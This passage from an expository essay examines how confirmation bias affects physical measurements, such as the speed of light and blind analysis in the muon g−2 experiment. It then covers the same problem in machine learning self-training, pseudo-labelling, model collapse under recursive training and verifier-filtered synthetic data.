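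One of those came from Louis Essen, who measured the frequencies at which radio waves resonate in a metal cavity of known size. Another physicist, Bol, used the same method and got 299,789.3 ± 0.4 km/s, which is below the modern value by about eight times his stated error. A thin layer of tarnish on the cavity's silver walls probably caused the discrepancy. Bol had used two frequencies, just enough to calculate the speed if the walls were ideal. Essen used four, and the extra measurements let him estimate the effect of the walls and correct for it.

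The new values also agreed suspiciously well, and Aslakson suspected that people had not published results that fitted less well. He quotes John O'Keefe, who in 1951 attributed the clustering of values in each decade to "human unwillingness to fly in the face of constituted authority". Later measurements, hundreds of times more precise, confirmed the new values. Conformity can produce agreement on a correct value as easily as on a wrong one, so close agreement is a reason to check the value further, not evidence that it is false.

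### How often error bars miss

Similar discrepancies have appeared in measurements of other physical quantities. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, give two cases. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. Six measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well before 1973, but later, more accurate ones all differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody has traced that gap to a fault in the experiments. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, finds similar jumps in the recommended values of the Planck constant, a basic quantity in quantum physics. The values converge over the decades, but several times a new one fell outside the error bars of the one before.

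In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) counted such misses on a larger scale, partly by comparing 320 measurements of seven physical constants, including the speed of light. If the stated errors were right and followed the usual bell curve, two measurements of the same constant would differ by more than twice their combined error 4.6% of the time, and by more than five times about once in two million comparisons. The actual rates were 22% and 7.8%.

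When results were published partly explains how measurements can agree too well and also disagree too often. Bailey found that two physics results were more likely to agree if they were published around the same time, which fits a pattern of tight clusters separated by jumps. Shared expectations or shared methods could cause this. Bailey also examined laboratories that measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Their results differed by more than five times their combined error 12% of the time, compared with 2.4% in particle physics. Not knowing the expected answer may account for some of that difference, but so may the subject matter, since many of these laboratories were doing difficult chemical analyses of things like food and sediment.

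### Hiding the answer from the experimenters

If experimenters stop looking for faults when their result nears the expected answer, one remedy is to hide how near it is. In a blind analysis, someone shifts all the data by a secret amount before the experimenters begin. They find and correct faults as usual, decide when they have finished, and only then learn the shift. In the invented example, a secret shift of 43 would have turned the first result into 299,783 and the corrected one into 299,818. The experimenter could not have used either figure to decide whether to carry on, so he would have needed another reason to stop, such as having no faults left to check.

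Isaac describes an elaborate version of blinding at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory. The muon g−2 experiment measured how quickly the magnetic axis of a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, turns in a magnetic field. An outsider changed the rate of the clock that timed the data by a small secret amount. Six groups then analysed the data separately, using different statistical techniques on different parts of it, and each group's analysis had its own additional secret shift. The collaboration removed these six shifts only after every group had finalised its result, so that the groups could compare their answers. The altered clock still prevented them from comparing any answer with theory or earlier experiments, and they learned its true rate only after deciding to publish. The result, published in 2021, differed from the theoretical prediction at the time by 4.2 standard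 deviations. An unblinded team might have been tempted to keep making corrections after seeing a gap that large.

Blinding removes one source of shared error, the experimenters' knowledge of the expected answer, but it does not help them find a fault that none of them has thought of. If all six groups had relied on a wrong value for the magnetic field, they could have agreed, removed the shifts and published the same mistake.

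### What agreement between witnesses proves

Philosophers have modeled sources as witnesses to work out when their agreement is evidence of truth. The main results are in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and *Against Coherence* (2005), by Erik Olsson. In these models, agreement makes a claim more probable only if the witnesses are at least partly independent and each has some credibility alone.

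Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a theft. A witness names the thief 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If she names Smith, the probability that Smith did it rises from 10% to 30%. If a second, equally reliable and independent witness also names Smith, it rises to 62%, and a third raises it to 86%. Witnesses who are usually wrong can therefore provide strong evidence when they agree, because they would seldom name the same innocent person by chance.

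If each witness names the thief only 10% of the time, she is guessing, and the probability stays at 10% however many witnesses name Smith. If each is right 30% of the time but the second merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 30%. If the second repeats the first 80% of the time and otherwise answers for herself, two votes for Smith raise it to only about 31%. The physicists of the 1930s were much better than guessers. Their weak point was independence, because although they built separate instruments, they all knew the accepted value.

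Bovens and Hartmann, as well as Olsson, also proved more generally that no measure of how well a set of claims fits together guarantees that the better-fitting set is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent, partly reliable and otherwise alike.

### Whether coherence is enough

Isaac uses the speed of light to argue against coherentists such as Chang, who judge measurements by how well they fit together. He thinks that if every measurement and theory on Earth agreed but none had independent contact with the world, the result would only be a larger version of the noon gun and the watchmaker's clock.

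In his 2019 paper, Isaac says the world's contribution appears in precision and in the convergence of different methods. Scientists can make a classification fit by redrawing its boundaries, as when they decide whether Pluto is a planet. They can't do that with numbers, because the distance between 5 and 6 is fixed before anyone measures. If repeated measurements scatter, changing a definition won't make them agree, so a precise result shows that something in the world is stable. As one example of convergence, Isaac describes how Jean Perrin found the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance by studying the random jostling of tiny grains in a liquid. Millikan reached a similar number from the electric charge on oil drops, where the same jostling was only a nuisance.

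The wrong value of the speed of light was also precise for its time, and several methods had converged on it, which is a problem for this argument. Isaac accepts that precision first made the wrong value more credible and later helped to overturn it. Shoran's precision mattered because noise could not explain a gap of one part in 18,000, but someone still had to compare its distances with distances measured in another way.

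A coherentist can reply that this comparison was itself a test of coherence. Radar distances disagreed with ground distances, and Aslakson changed the value for the speed of light to make them agree. Isaac grants that coherence played this part, but answers that the search was tied to real distances, which decided whether an aircraft reached its target. The two sides may be closer than they sound, because if coherence includes agreement with surveyed distances and with where the bombs fell, it already includes information from outside the laboratory, and few coherentists would want to leave that out. But a physicist can't use coherence alone, even in this broad sense, to decide which disagreement to take seriously or which belief to give up. Aslakson could have made the figures agree by changing the surveyed distances instead. He changed the speed because the surveyors had not used it, whereas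 the physicists whose laboratory measurements supported the old value had known what answer to expect.

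## Classifiers trained on their own labels

The physicists of the 1930s probably stopped looking for faults once a result came near the value they expected. A classifier trained on its own labels is open to a similar error, because each round of training pushes it to repeat its earlier answers. Developers use the method anyway, since a person has to read a web page to say what kind of page it is, while a program can download millions of unlabelled pages cheaply. Self-training usually goes like this:

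1. Train a classifier on a few examples that people have labelled.
2. Use the classifier to label the remaining examples. These guesses are pseudo-labels.
3. Keep the pseudo-labels with high confidence and set the others aside.
4. Train again on the human labels and the kept pseudo-labels together.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the labels stop changing, or for a fixed number of rounds.

Nothing in steps 2 to 5 compares a pseudo-label with the truth, yet the loop often corrects more mistakes than it adds.

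### Two meanings of "plant"

An early success was Yarowsky's 1995 paper, *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*. He wanted a program to tell which meaning of a word a writer intended, such as whether a "plant" is a living thing or a factory. He collected 7,538 uses of "plant" and used two seed words to label the first examples. He labelled the 82 containing "life" as living plants and the 106 containing "manufacturing" as factories, which left 98% unlabelled. The program learned further clues from the labelled examples, such as that "animal" nearby suggested a living plant and "equipment" suggested a factory. It used the new clues to label more examples, learned more clues from those, and so on.

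Yarowsky also used the rule that a word usually keeps one meaning throughout a document. In 37,232 hand-labelled examples, a word that appeared more than once in a document had the document's main meaning 99.8% of the time. So if the program labelled five uses of "plant" in an article as living and one as a factory, it could change the one to match the rest. With seed words from dictionary definitions and this rule applied in every round, the program averaged 96.5% accuracy on twelve words. The same kind of classifier scored 96.1% when trained on hand-labelled examples without the rule. Self-training without the rule scored 94.8%, so the rule accounts for self-training's lead over hand-labelled training. The program needed no hand-labelled examples for training, but its seeds came from a dictionary and Yarowsky had tested the rule on human labels.

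The choice of seeds could greatly affect accuracy. For "sake", which can mean benefit or a Japanese drink, two seed words led to 59.6% accuracy, well below the 82.8% from always guessing the more common meaning. Dictionary seeds raised accuracy to 95.8%. The program could drop a label if later clues made it look doubtful, and Yarowsky reports that it usually corrected its early mistakes this way. But it could get stuck relying on a strong, misleading clue. To help it discard such clues, he widened the stretch of text it examined and randomly varied the confidence it required.

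### Two views of a web page

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) describes two classifiers that labelled examples for each other. The task was to find course home pages among 1,051 pages from university computer science departments. One classifier used only the words on a page, and the other only the words in links pointing to it. Both started from the same 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier added four pages to a shared training set, the one it most confidently labelled a course page and the three it most confidently labelled as other pages. Both then retrained.

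| Classifier | Error with 12 labels | Error after co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Words in links | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Labeling every page "not a course page" would have been wrong 22% of the time. The test was small, using five random splits of one set of pages, but the combined error fell by more than half.

Co-training helps if the two views are independent once the true label is fixed, because one classifier's mistakes then act as random errors in the other's training labels. Suppose, using invented figures, that half the pages are course pages, the link classifier mislabels 20% of each kind, and "homework" appears on 60% of course pages and 5% of others. If the link classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the words on the page, "homework" will appear on 49% of the pages it labels as course pages and 16% of the rest. This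 association is weaker than the true one but in the same direction, so the page classifier can learn it from enough pages. The page classifier then makes its mistakes on different pages and can correct the link classifier in turn.

A classifier that labels pages only for itself lacks this protection. If it wrongly treats "seminar" as a sign of a course page, it will label pages containing that word as course pages, and the word will then predict the label very well in the data used for retraining.

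Blum and Mitchell proved that if the views are fully independent and some technical conditions hold, a first classifier only slightly better than chance is enough to reach any desired accuracy from unlabelled examples. They also remark that their theorem can be read as showing that the independence assumption is less plausible than it seems. The first classifier has to be better than chance because, as in the three-classifier formula, unlabelled data can't rule out the reverse of every label.

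### How a network becomes sure of its mistakes

In self-training, confirmation bias occurs when a model reinforces its mistakes by training on them as correct labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They gave a neural network true labels for 500 photographs and let it label the rest, updating those labels after each pass through the data. These pseudo-labels were "soft", meaning they were probabilities, such as 70% cat and 30% dog.

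The self-trained network misclassified 52.4% of the photographs held back for checking, while a network trained on the 500 true labels alone misclassified 43.6% of test photographs. Self-training seems to have done harm, although the comparison isn't exact because the network trained only on true labels also had extra safeguards against overfitting. With 4,000 true labels, self-training reduced the error from 19.3% to 11.4%. Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's certainty in its wrong answers rose sharply during training.

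Part of the reason is that networks adjust their parameters after each small batch of examples, here 100 photographs. With only 500 true labels, each batch contained about one true label, and the other labels were the network's own predictions.

Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels, so a picture made of 70% cat photograph and 30% truck photograph gets the label "70% cat, 30% truck". This discourages extreme confidence. The second was to include at least 16 examples with true labels in every batch.

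| Training method | Error with 500 true labels | Error with 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

How well the remedies worked depended on the network. Another design still had an error rate of 29.5% with both remedies and 500 labels. Randomly switching off a tenth of its units during training cut this to 14.1%, but switching off three tenths raised it to 30.6%. Arazo and colleagues could choose between such settings because they had another 5,000 labelled photographs to test them on, ten times the number of labelled photographs used in training. They also built in the assumption that the ten categories were equally common, to stop the network from putting every photograph in the same category.

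Early mistakes do the most damage. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that adding pseudo-labels from another source helped more at the start of training than later.

### One set of marks, two tasks

Retraining can improve one classifier and worsen another even when both use the same unlabelled examples. Suppose half the students in an exam have marks spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the other half between 6 and 10. A classifier divides them with a single cut-off. To retrain, it finds the average mark below the cut-off and the average mark above it, then moves the cut-off to the midpoint of the two.

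The first cut-off, set from a few labelled examples, is 3, just inside the lower cluster. The marks below it average 1.5 and those above it average 7.1, so the cut-off moves to the midpoint, 4.3. In the next round the averages are 2 and 8, and the cut-off moves to 5 and stays there. If it had started anywhere in the gap between the clusters, it would have reached 5 in one round.

Suppose everyone who attended the course scored at least 6 and nobody else scored above 4. If the task is to tell who attended, retraining corrects the classifier. But if the task is to tell who passed, and the pass mark is 3, the classifier starts with no errors and retraining introduces them.

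| Round | Cut-off | Error on "attended" | Error on "passed" | Distance from cut-off to nearest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 12.5% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 0% | 12.5% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 0% | 12.5% | 1 |

If confidence grows with distance from the cut-off, the classifier's confidence in the cases closest to the cut-off rises in both tasks. Keeping only the confident labels doesn't help. Excluding marks within one point of the cut-off moves the cut-off first to 4.5 and then towards 5. Only a labelled student with a mark between 3 and 4 could distinguish the two tasks.

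### When neighbours correct mistakes

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that self-training removes label errors under certain conditions. Their classifier has to fit the pseudo-labels while giving the same label to an example and to slightly altered versions of it. It can't easily keep a wrong label on an example whose neighbours have correct ones, because it would have to change the neighbours' labels too. The conditions are:

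- **Expansion:** any set of examples from one class, up to the size of the mislabelled set, becomes more than three times as large when its neighbours are added (or takes in the whole class).
- **Separation:** only a small fraction of examples, μ, lie so close to another class that a slight alteration could change their true label.
- **Initial accuracy:** fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong.

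The error of the best classifier under this training rule then satisfies

new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × old error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

where c is the expansion factor or 1 divided by the worst class's error rate, whichever is smaller. If 10% of the pseudo-labels in every class are wrong, the expansion factor is 6 and μ is 0.1%, then c is 6 and the new error is at most 0.4 × 10% + 2.4 × 0.1%, or 4.24%. If c were 3, the first term would equal the old error and the formula would promise no improvement.

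The pass-mark task violates separation because marks of 2.9 and 3.1 are neighbours with different true labels. Nobody could discover this from the marks alone, since separation depends on the true labels.

Wei and colleagues tested expansion on images from a generator that produced each category on request, so they knew the true labels. Their classifier mislabelled about 6% of the images, and about 20% of images had a close neighbour among the mislabelled ones. That is roughly a threefold expansion, though it doesn't show that every smaller set expands as much. Self-training on new images raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.7%. Self-training corrected mislabelled images more often when they were closer to correctly labelled ones, as the theory predicts.

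The one-third limit is enough for the proof but not always necessary in practice. A classifier trained on plain handwritten digits began with 57.3% accuracy on digits with photographic backgrounds, which did not meet the limit, yet Wei and colleagues' full method raised its accuracy to 93.8%. On photographs of house numbers, its accuracy rose only from 35.8% to 46.8%.

### Following a slow change

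Self-training can also keep a classifier up to date if its examples change slowly. Suppose the examiners add one bonus point to everyone's mark each year. After the first year the marks run from 1 to 5 and from 7 to 11, so a cut-off at 5 still separates the clusters, and retraining moves it to 6. After six years the cut-off has moved to 11, which is correct. If the examiners instead add all six points at once, every mark is above 5, so the classifier labels every student as having attended and has no second group from which to learn a better cut-off.

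Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested self-training on American high-school portraits that people had labelled by gender. Their network trained on labelled portraits from 1905 to 1935 and had to classify portraits from 1969 to 1973. It also had 14,000 unlabelled portraits from the years between. A second test started with labelled digits rotated by up to 5 degrees and ended with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees.

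| Method | Accuracy on late portraits | Accuracy on rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| No self-training | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Self-training on the final group only | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images mixed together | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Self-training on each group in order | 83.8% | 87.9% |

Kumar and colleagues then replaced the intermediate angles with mixtures that contained a growing share of fully rotated digits. The collection as a whole still changed gradually, but each digit jumped by about 55 degrees, and accuracy fell to 33.5%.

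Their guarantee is much weaker than these results. Leaving out the error from having limited data, it says that after T steps

final loss ≤ β^(T+1) × initial loss, with β = 2/(1 − ρR)

The loss counts wrong answers and also penalises right ones that fall too near the boundary. ρ is the farthest any example moves in one step, and 1/R is the margin the classifier is trained to keep between the examples and its boundary. The result applies only when ρ is smaller than this margin. If examples move by half the margin at each step, β is 4, so an initial loss of 0.1% could grow to 25.6% after three steps, and after four the formula gives no guarantee. Kumar and colleagues constructed cases where the loss does grow exponentially. They also showed that one round of self-training can double the loss even when the data haven't changed. After a sudden shift, a classifier that started with no errors can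 get every example wrong, and self-training on the new data may not help.

In one study, "hard" labels, which name a single category, worked better than "soft" labels, which give each category a probability. Accuracy on rotated digits was 83.8% with hard labels and 44.1% with soft ones. Arazo and colleagues had found the reverse, probably because their data did not shift. A classifier already fits its own probabilities perfectly, so training on soft labels does little to adapt it when the data change. When the data stay the same, the bigger risk is overconfidence, which soft labels help limit.

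### How many rounds to run

More rounds of self-training can undo an improvement and leave a model worse than it started. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, explain this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. They studied models with more weights than training examples. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later model learns from its predecessor's predictions on fresh inputs. Each round removes some of the random error that the first model picked up from the noise, but it also loses part of the true pattern, which adds systematic error.

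The table shows squared errors calculated from their formula, using invented values for a model with twice as many weights as examples. The true pattern has a variance of 25 and the noise a variance of 4. Each error is rounded separately.

| Rounds of self-training | Systematic error | Random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
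| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

Three rounds are best here. If the rounds continued forever, the model would predict zero for everything, with no random error and a systematic error of 25. Successive models would then agree almost perfectly, so agreement between rounds is a poor way to decide when to stop. Wu and colleagues propose using a statistical estimate of the error instead.

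The amount of training within each round matters too. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) used self-training to label emotion and emphasis in speech. When the model made 50 passes through the data between relabellings, one score for emphasis labels fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 (1 is perfect), and its emotion labels became less accurate than the starting model's. Ten passes gave the most consistent results.

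### Deciding which labels to keep

Much recent work is about step 3, choosing which pseudo-labels to trust. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes three widely used methods. FixMatch applies one fixed confidence threshold, FlexMatch adapts the threshold to each category, and FreeMatch adjusts it automatically. The paper also found that a learned procedure for correcting pseudo-labels could make results worse unless combined with a way to select which ones to use.

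All these thresholds rely on confidence, which confirmation bias inflates. *CoVar* (2026) reports that high-confidence pseudo-labels are sometimes wrong, and that training reinforces these errors once they pass the threshold. *When Confidence Fails* (2025) found that threshold methods accepted more pseudo-labels, and many more false ones, as true labels became scarcer, which is when developers most need the filter to work. *CoVar* also checks how the remaining probability is spread over the other categories, and *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results for Semi-Supervised 3D Medical Image Segmentation?* (2026) requires labels to be consistent across views as well as confident. These additional tests can catch unstable mistakes, but a mistake that is both confident and consistent will pass.

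Even well-calibrated confidence scores can produce biased results once a researcher turns them into definite labels. Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, derives this bias for studies that use such labels to compare groups. Suppose people labelled as members of a group have a 90% average probability of belonging to it, and everyone else has 15%. With no other variables to control for, a true income gap of £100 between members and non-members will appear as £75 (0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75), however many people the study includes. Kurbucz recommends using the probabilities themselves, which avoids this bias if they are calibrated.

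Checking a classifier's calibration requires true labels that it has not trained on. *CW-BASS v2* (2026), which labels images pixel by pixel, shows why. If a developer estimates the error rate of the pseudo-labels from the classifier's errors on its training labels, the estimate falls to zero as the classifier memorises those labels. A threshold that loosens when errors seem rare will then admit more pseudo-labels, however bad they are. *CW-BASS v2* therefore sets aside some labelled images for calibration only. In one test it set aside about nine images, and treating every pixel in them as independent evidence would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

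## Generative models trained on their own output

A classifier in self-training generates only labels for real photographs or web pages, but a generative model can generate whole training examples, such as new text or images. If developers train each new model only on the output of the last one, no real data enters the process after the first generation. This can cause model collapse, a loss of diversity and accuracy. It happens even to a model with two parameters, where the effect is easy to calculate.

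### Fitting a bell curve again and again

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) works out how fast a normal distribution (the bell curve) degrades when it is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. The procedure starts with n measurements from a normal distribution with variance σ². Each round fits a new normal distribution to the current measurements, then replaces them with n new ones drawn from that fit.

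The maximum-likelihood fit is the curve that makes the data most probable. Its mean is the sample average, m, and its variance is the average squared distance of the measurements from m. This variance tends to be too small, because m sits in the middle of whichever measurements happened to come up, so they lie closer to m than to the true mean μ. The exact relation is

average of (x − m)² = average of (x − μ)² − (m − μ)²

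The first term on the right has an expected value of σ², and the second has an expected value of σ²/n. The expected variance of the fit is therefore σ²(1 − 1/n). Every generation repeats the reduction, so after k generations

expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/n)^k

Meanwhile the mean wanders, because each fit misses the previous mean by a random amount. The steps get smaller as the curve narrows, and they add up to

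expected squared distance of the mean from μ = σ² × (1 − (1 − 1/n)^k)

The two expressions sum to σ², so on average the curve shifts as much as it narrows. The table gives values for n = 100 and a starting variance of 1.

| Generations | Average variance | Variance in a typical (median) run | Root-mean-square distance of the mean from its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
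| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.00004 | 1.00 |

The variance in a typical run falls below the average across runs because each generation multiplies it by a random factor. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original, so equal percentage rises and falls shrink the variance, while a few runs with unusually high variance keep the average up. For the same reason, dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as statisticians often do to make each fitted variance correct on average, doesn't prevent the collapse. The expected variance then stays at 1, but Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance in a single run still goes to zero. With n = 100, it typically falls to about 0.36 after 100 generations.

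Someone who compared each model only with its predecessor would see nothing wrong. With n = 100, the mean typically moves by a tenth of the current standard deviation from one model to the next, which is ordinary sampling error. The captain and the watchmaker likewise agreed on the time every day while both drifted later.

Larger samples slow the process in proportion. With a million measurements per generation, the typical variance would take about 350,000 generations to halve.

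### Why rare cases disappear first

Suresh and colleagues also study a crude language model made up only of word frequencies. The program counts how often each word occurs in a text, generates a new text of the same length by sampling words at those frequencies, and counts again. If a word does not appear in one generation, its frequency becomes zero and it can never return.

By their formula, a word that occurred once in a long original text has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations. A word that occurred ten times has about an 82% chance, and one that occurred a hundred times is almost certain to survive. The text can therefore lose many of its rare words while its common words keep roughly their original frequencies.

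### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the effect widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned the model on the real text, cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and had the model continue each block for another 64. They then trained the next generation on the continuations, which made up a data set of the same size. They measured the results by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Fine-tuning on the real text brought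 perplexity down from 115 to 34, which means the model was about as uncertain of each token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones.

Later generations, trained without any of the original text, did worse. The paper reports a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe a graph from the study's 2023 version in which perplexity rises, falls back and levels off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

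The damage is easier to see in the samples. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but relevant sentences about architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition was the cause by penalising repeated phrases, but this made later models worse and doubled the perplexity.

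Over the generations, the models produced more of the sequences to which the first model assigned high probability. They also produced some that the first model would almost never have generated, so their errors included additions as well as omissions.

Beam search, which the models used to generate text, contributed along with sampling error. It looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it favours common phrasing even when the model has learned the rare cases correctly.

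### Keeping the old data

In both the bell-curve procedure and the main *Nature* experiment, each generation's data replace the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with accumulation, which keeps the real data and adds each model's output to them.

They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When synthetic stories replaced the old data, the error on held-out stories rose with every generation. When the data accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so they tested a version in which the synthetic data grew just as fast but nothing old remained. The models still got worse, though more slowly. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment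 concerns keeping the original data, whoever wrote them.)

A model that generates molecular shapes gave a similar result. For a model that generates faces, accumulation slowed the damage but did not stop it. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. Let c be the expected squared error of a model trained on the real data alone, and count that model as generation 1. Each later generation adds a batch of synthetic data with fresh random noise. The expected error at generation k depends on what the model trains on:

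| Training data for generation k | Expected error | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch from the previous model | c × k | 10c | 100c |
| k batches, all from the previous model | c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) | 2.9c | 5.2c |
| The real batch and every synthetic batch so far | c × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/k²) | 1.55c | 1.63c |

When each model's output replaces the earlier training data, the next model carries over all of the previous error and adds its own. If the data accumulate instead, the tenth batch is a tenth of the total when it arrives, so its noise shifts the fit a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error. The total squared error therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's, even though real data make up only 1% of the total by generation 100. Later models in this setting are still worse than the first, because they add noise but no new information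 about the world.

### What counts as collapse

Whether model collapse is a serious threat depends partly on what the term means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some papers require the average error to grow without limit, while others count any increase, the loss of rare cases, or the appearance of things that never occurred in the real data. In one experiment, an image model's error had doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original paper called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

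Repeatedly fitting a bell curve to its own samples shows how much can depend on the definition of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, if each fit estimates the variance by dividing by n − 1, the expected distance between the fitted distribution and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from random drift in the mean, not from the loss of rare cases. The growth also depends on the variance formula. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the expected variance from falling, so the mean's steps do not shrink on average. With the maximum-likelihood fit, which divides by n, the mean's expected squared distance from its start never exceeds the original variance, σ², although the variance collapses faster.

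Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, and colleagues argue that replacement is unrealistic because the internet's data remains available after a model is trained. They expect companies to keep training on real and synthetic data together, so they expect no catastrophic rise in average error. They quote an opposing paper, *Strong Model Collapse* by Dohmatob and others, which holds that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent a critical degradation unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The two positions partly concern different things, since error can stay bounded and still be higher than it would have been with real data alone.

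Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how long the word-frequency model would take to shrink to a single word, and conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of such a collapse. But a rare word can vanish in a few generations. The researchers acknowledge this danger and predict that models will lose some rare cases, though they can't say how many or how fast.

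Their argument about realism is strong for pre-training on the web, which is what they set out to judge. It is weaker for a company that loses the right to use the original data and then repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own output, because that is much closer to the replacement setting.

### Filtering with a verifier

Developers rarely train on everything a model produces. They usually filter out bad outputs first, and the filter adds information. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for linear regression.

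With a single input x, the model predicts y as θx plus noise, and the task is to find the true slope θ*. A first model estimates the slope from real data and then generates pairs of x and y. A verifier answers yes or no to each pair, and a new model trains on the accepted ones. The verifier has its own idea of the slope, θc, and accepts a pair if

|y − θc x| ≤ r|x| + s

where r sets how strict it is and s allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θc and θ*. It never reveals θc, but its answers still carry information about it. Suppose the verifier's slope is 2.1 and the model's is 1.6. For positive x, most generated points lie below the verifier's line, so it rejects more low points than high ones. A line fitted to the remaining points is steeper than 1.6.

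Each round therefore moves the model towards θc. This reduces the random error left over from the small real data set, since models that started too high and models that started too low both move to the same place. But it also introduces the verifier's bias. To see the trade-off, suppose that the first estimate is right on average with a variance of 1, that each round halves the distance to θc, and that synthetic data are unlimited (all invented simplifications). After k rounds, with a verifier whose bias is b,

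expected squared error = (1/2^k)² + (1 − 1/2^k)² × b²

| Rounds | No bias | Bias of 0.5 | Bias of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.24 | 2.11 |
| Without end | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Even the worst of these verifiers helps in the first round, because the random error falls quickly while the bias is still small. After that, the bias dominates. Yi and colleagues prove that, if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model ends up at θc wherever it started. A stricter verifier only gets it there faster. A developer who expects the early gains to continue could therefore run too many rounds, as with the self-trained regression models, which did best after three.

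Under the same rule, a model could not improve by acting as its own verifier. If θc always equalled the model's current slope, the verifier would reject as many high points as low ones, and the slope would change only through sampling noise.

Experiments by Yi and colleagues show how much outside information a verifier can supply. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Each time, they used only the 10% of images rated most realistic by a verifier, a classifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the generator reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But the verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 images. Verifiers trained on fewer images brought smaller gains, and some made the generator worse.

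In another test, a small language model wrote summaries of news articles, and Yi and colleagues kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with summaries written by people. The model's scores rose over several rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, they fluctuated around the starting level. Because the filter relied on human-written summaries, the improvement is not evidence that a model can judge its own summaries.

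### When a perfect verifier is too strict

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study an unbiased verifier that knows the true relationship and accepts a generated answer if it lies within a distance δ of the correct one. They find that even this verifier can do harm if it is too strict.

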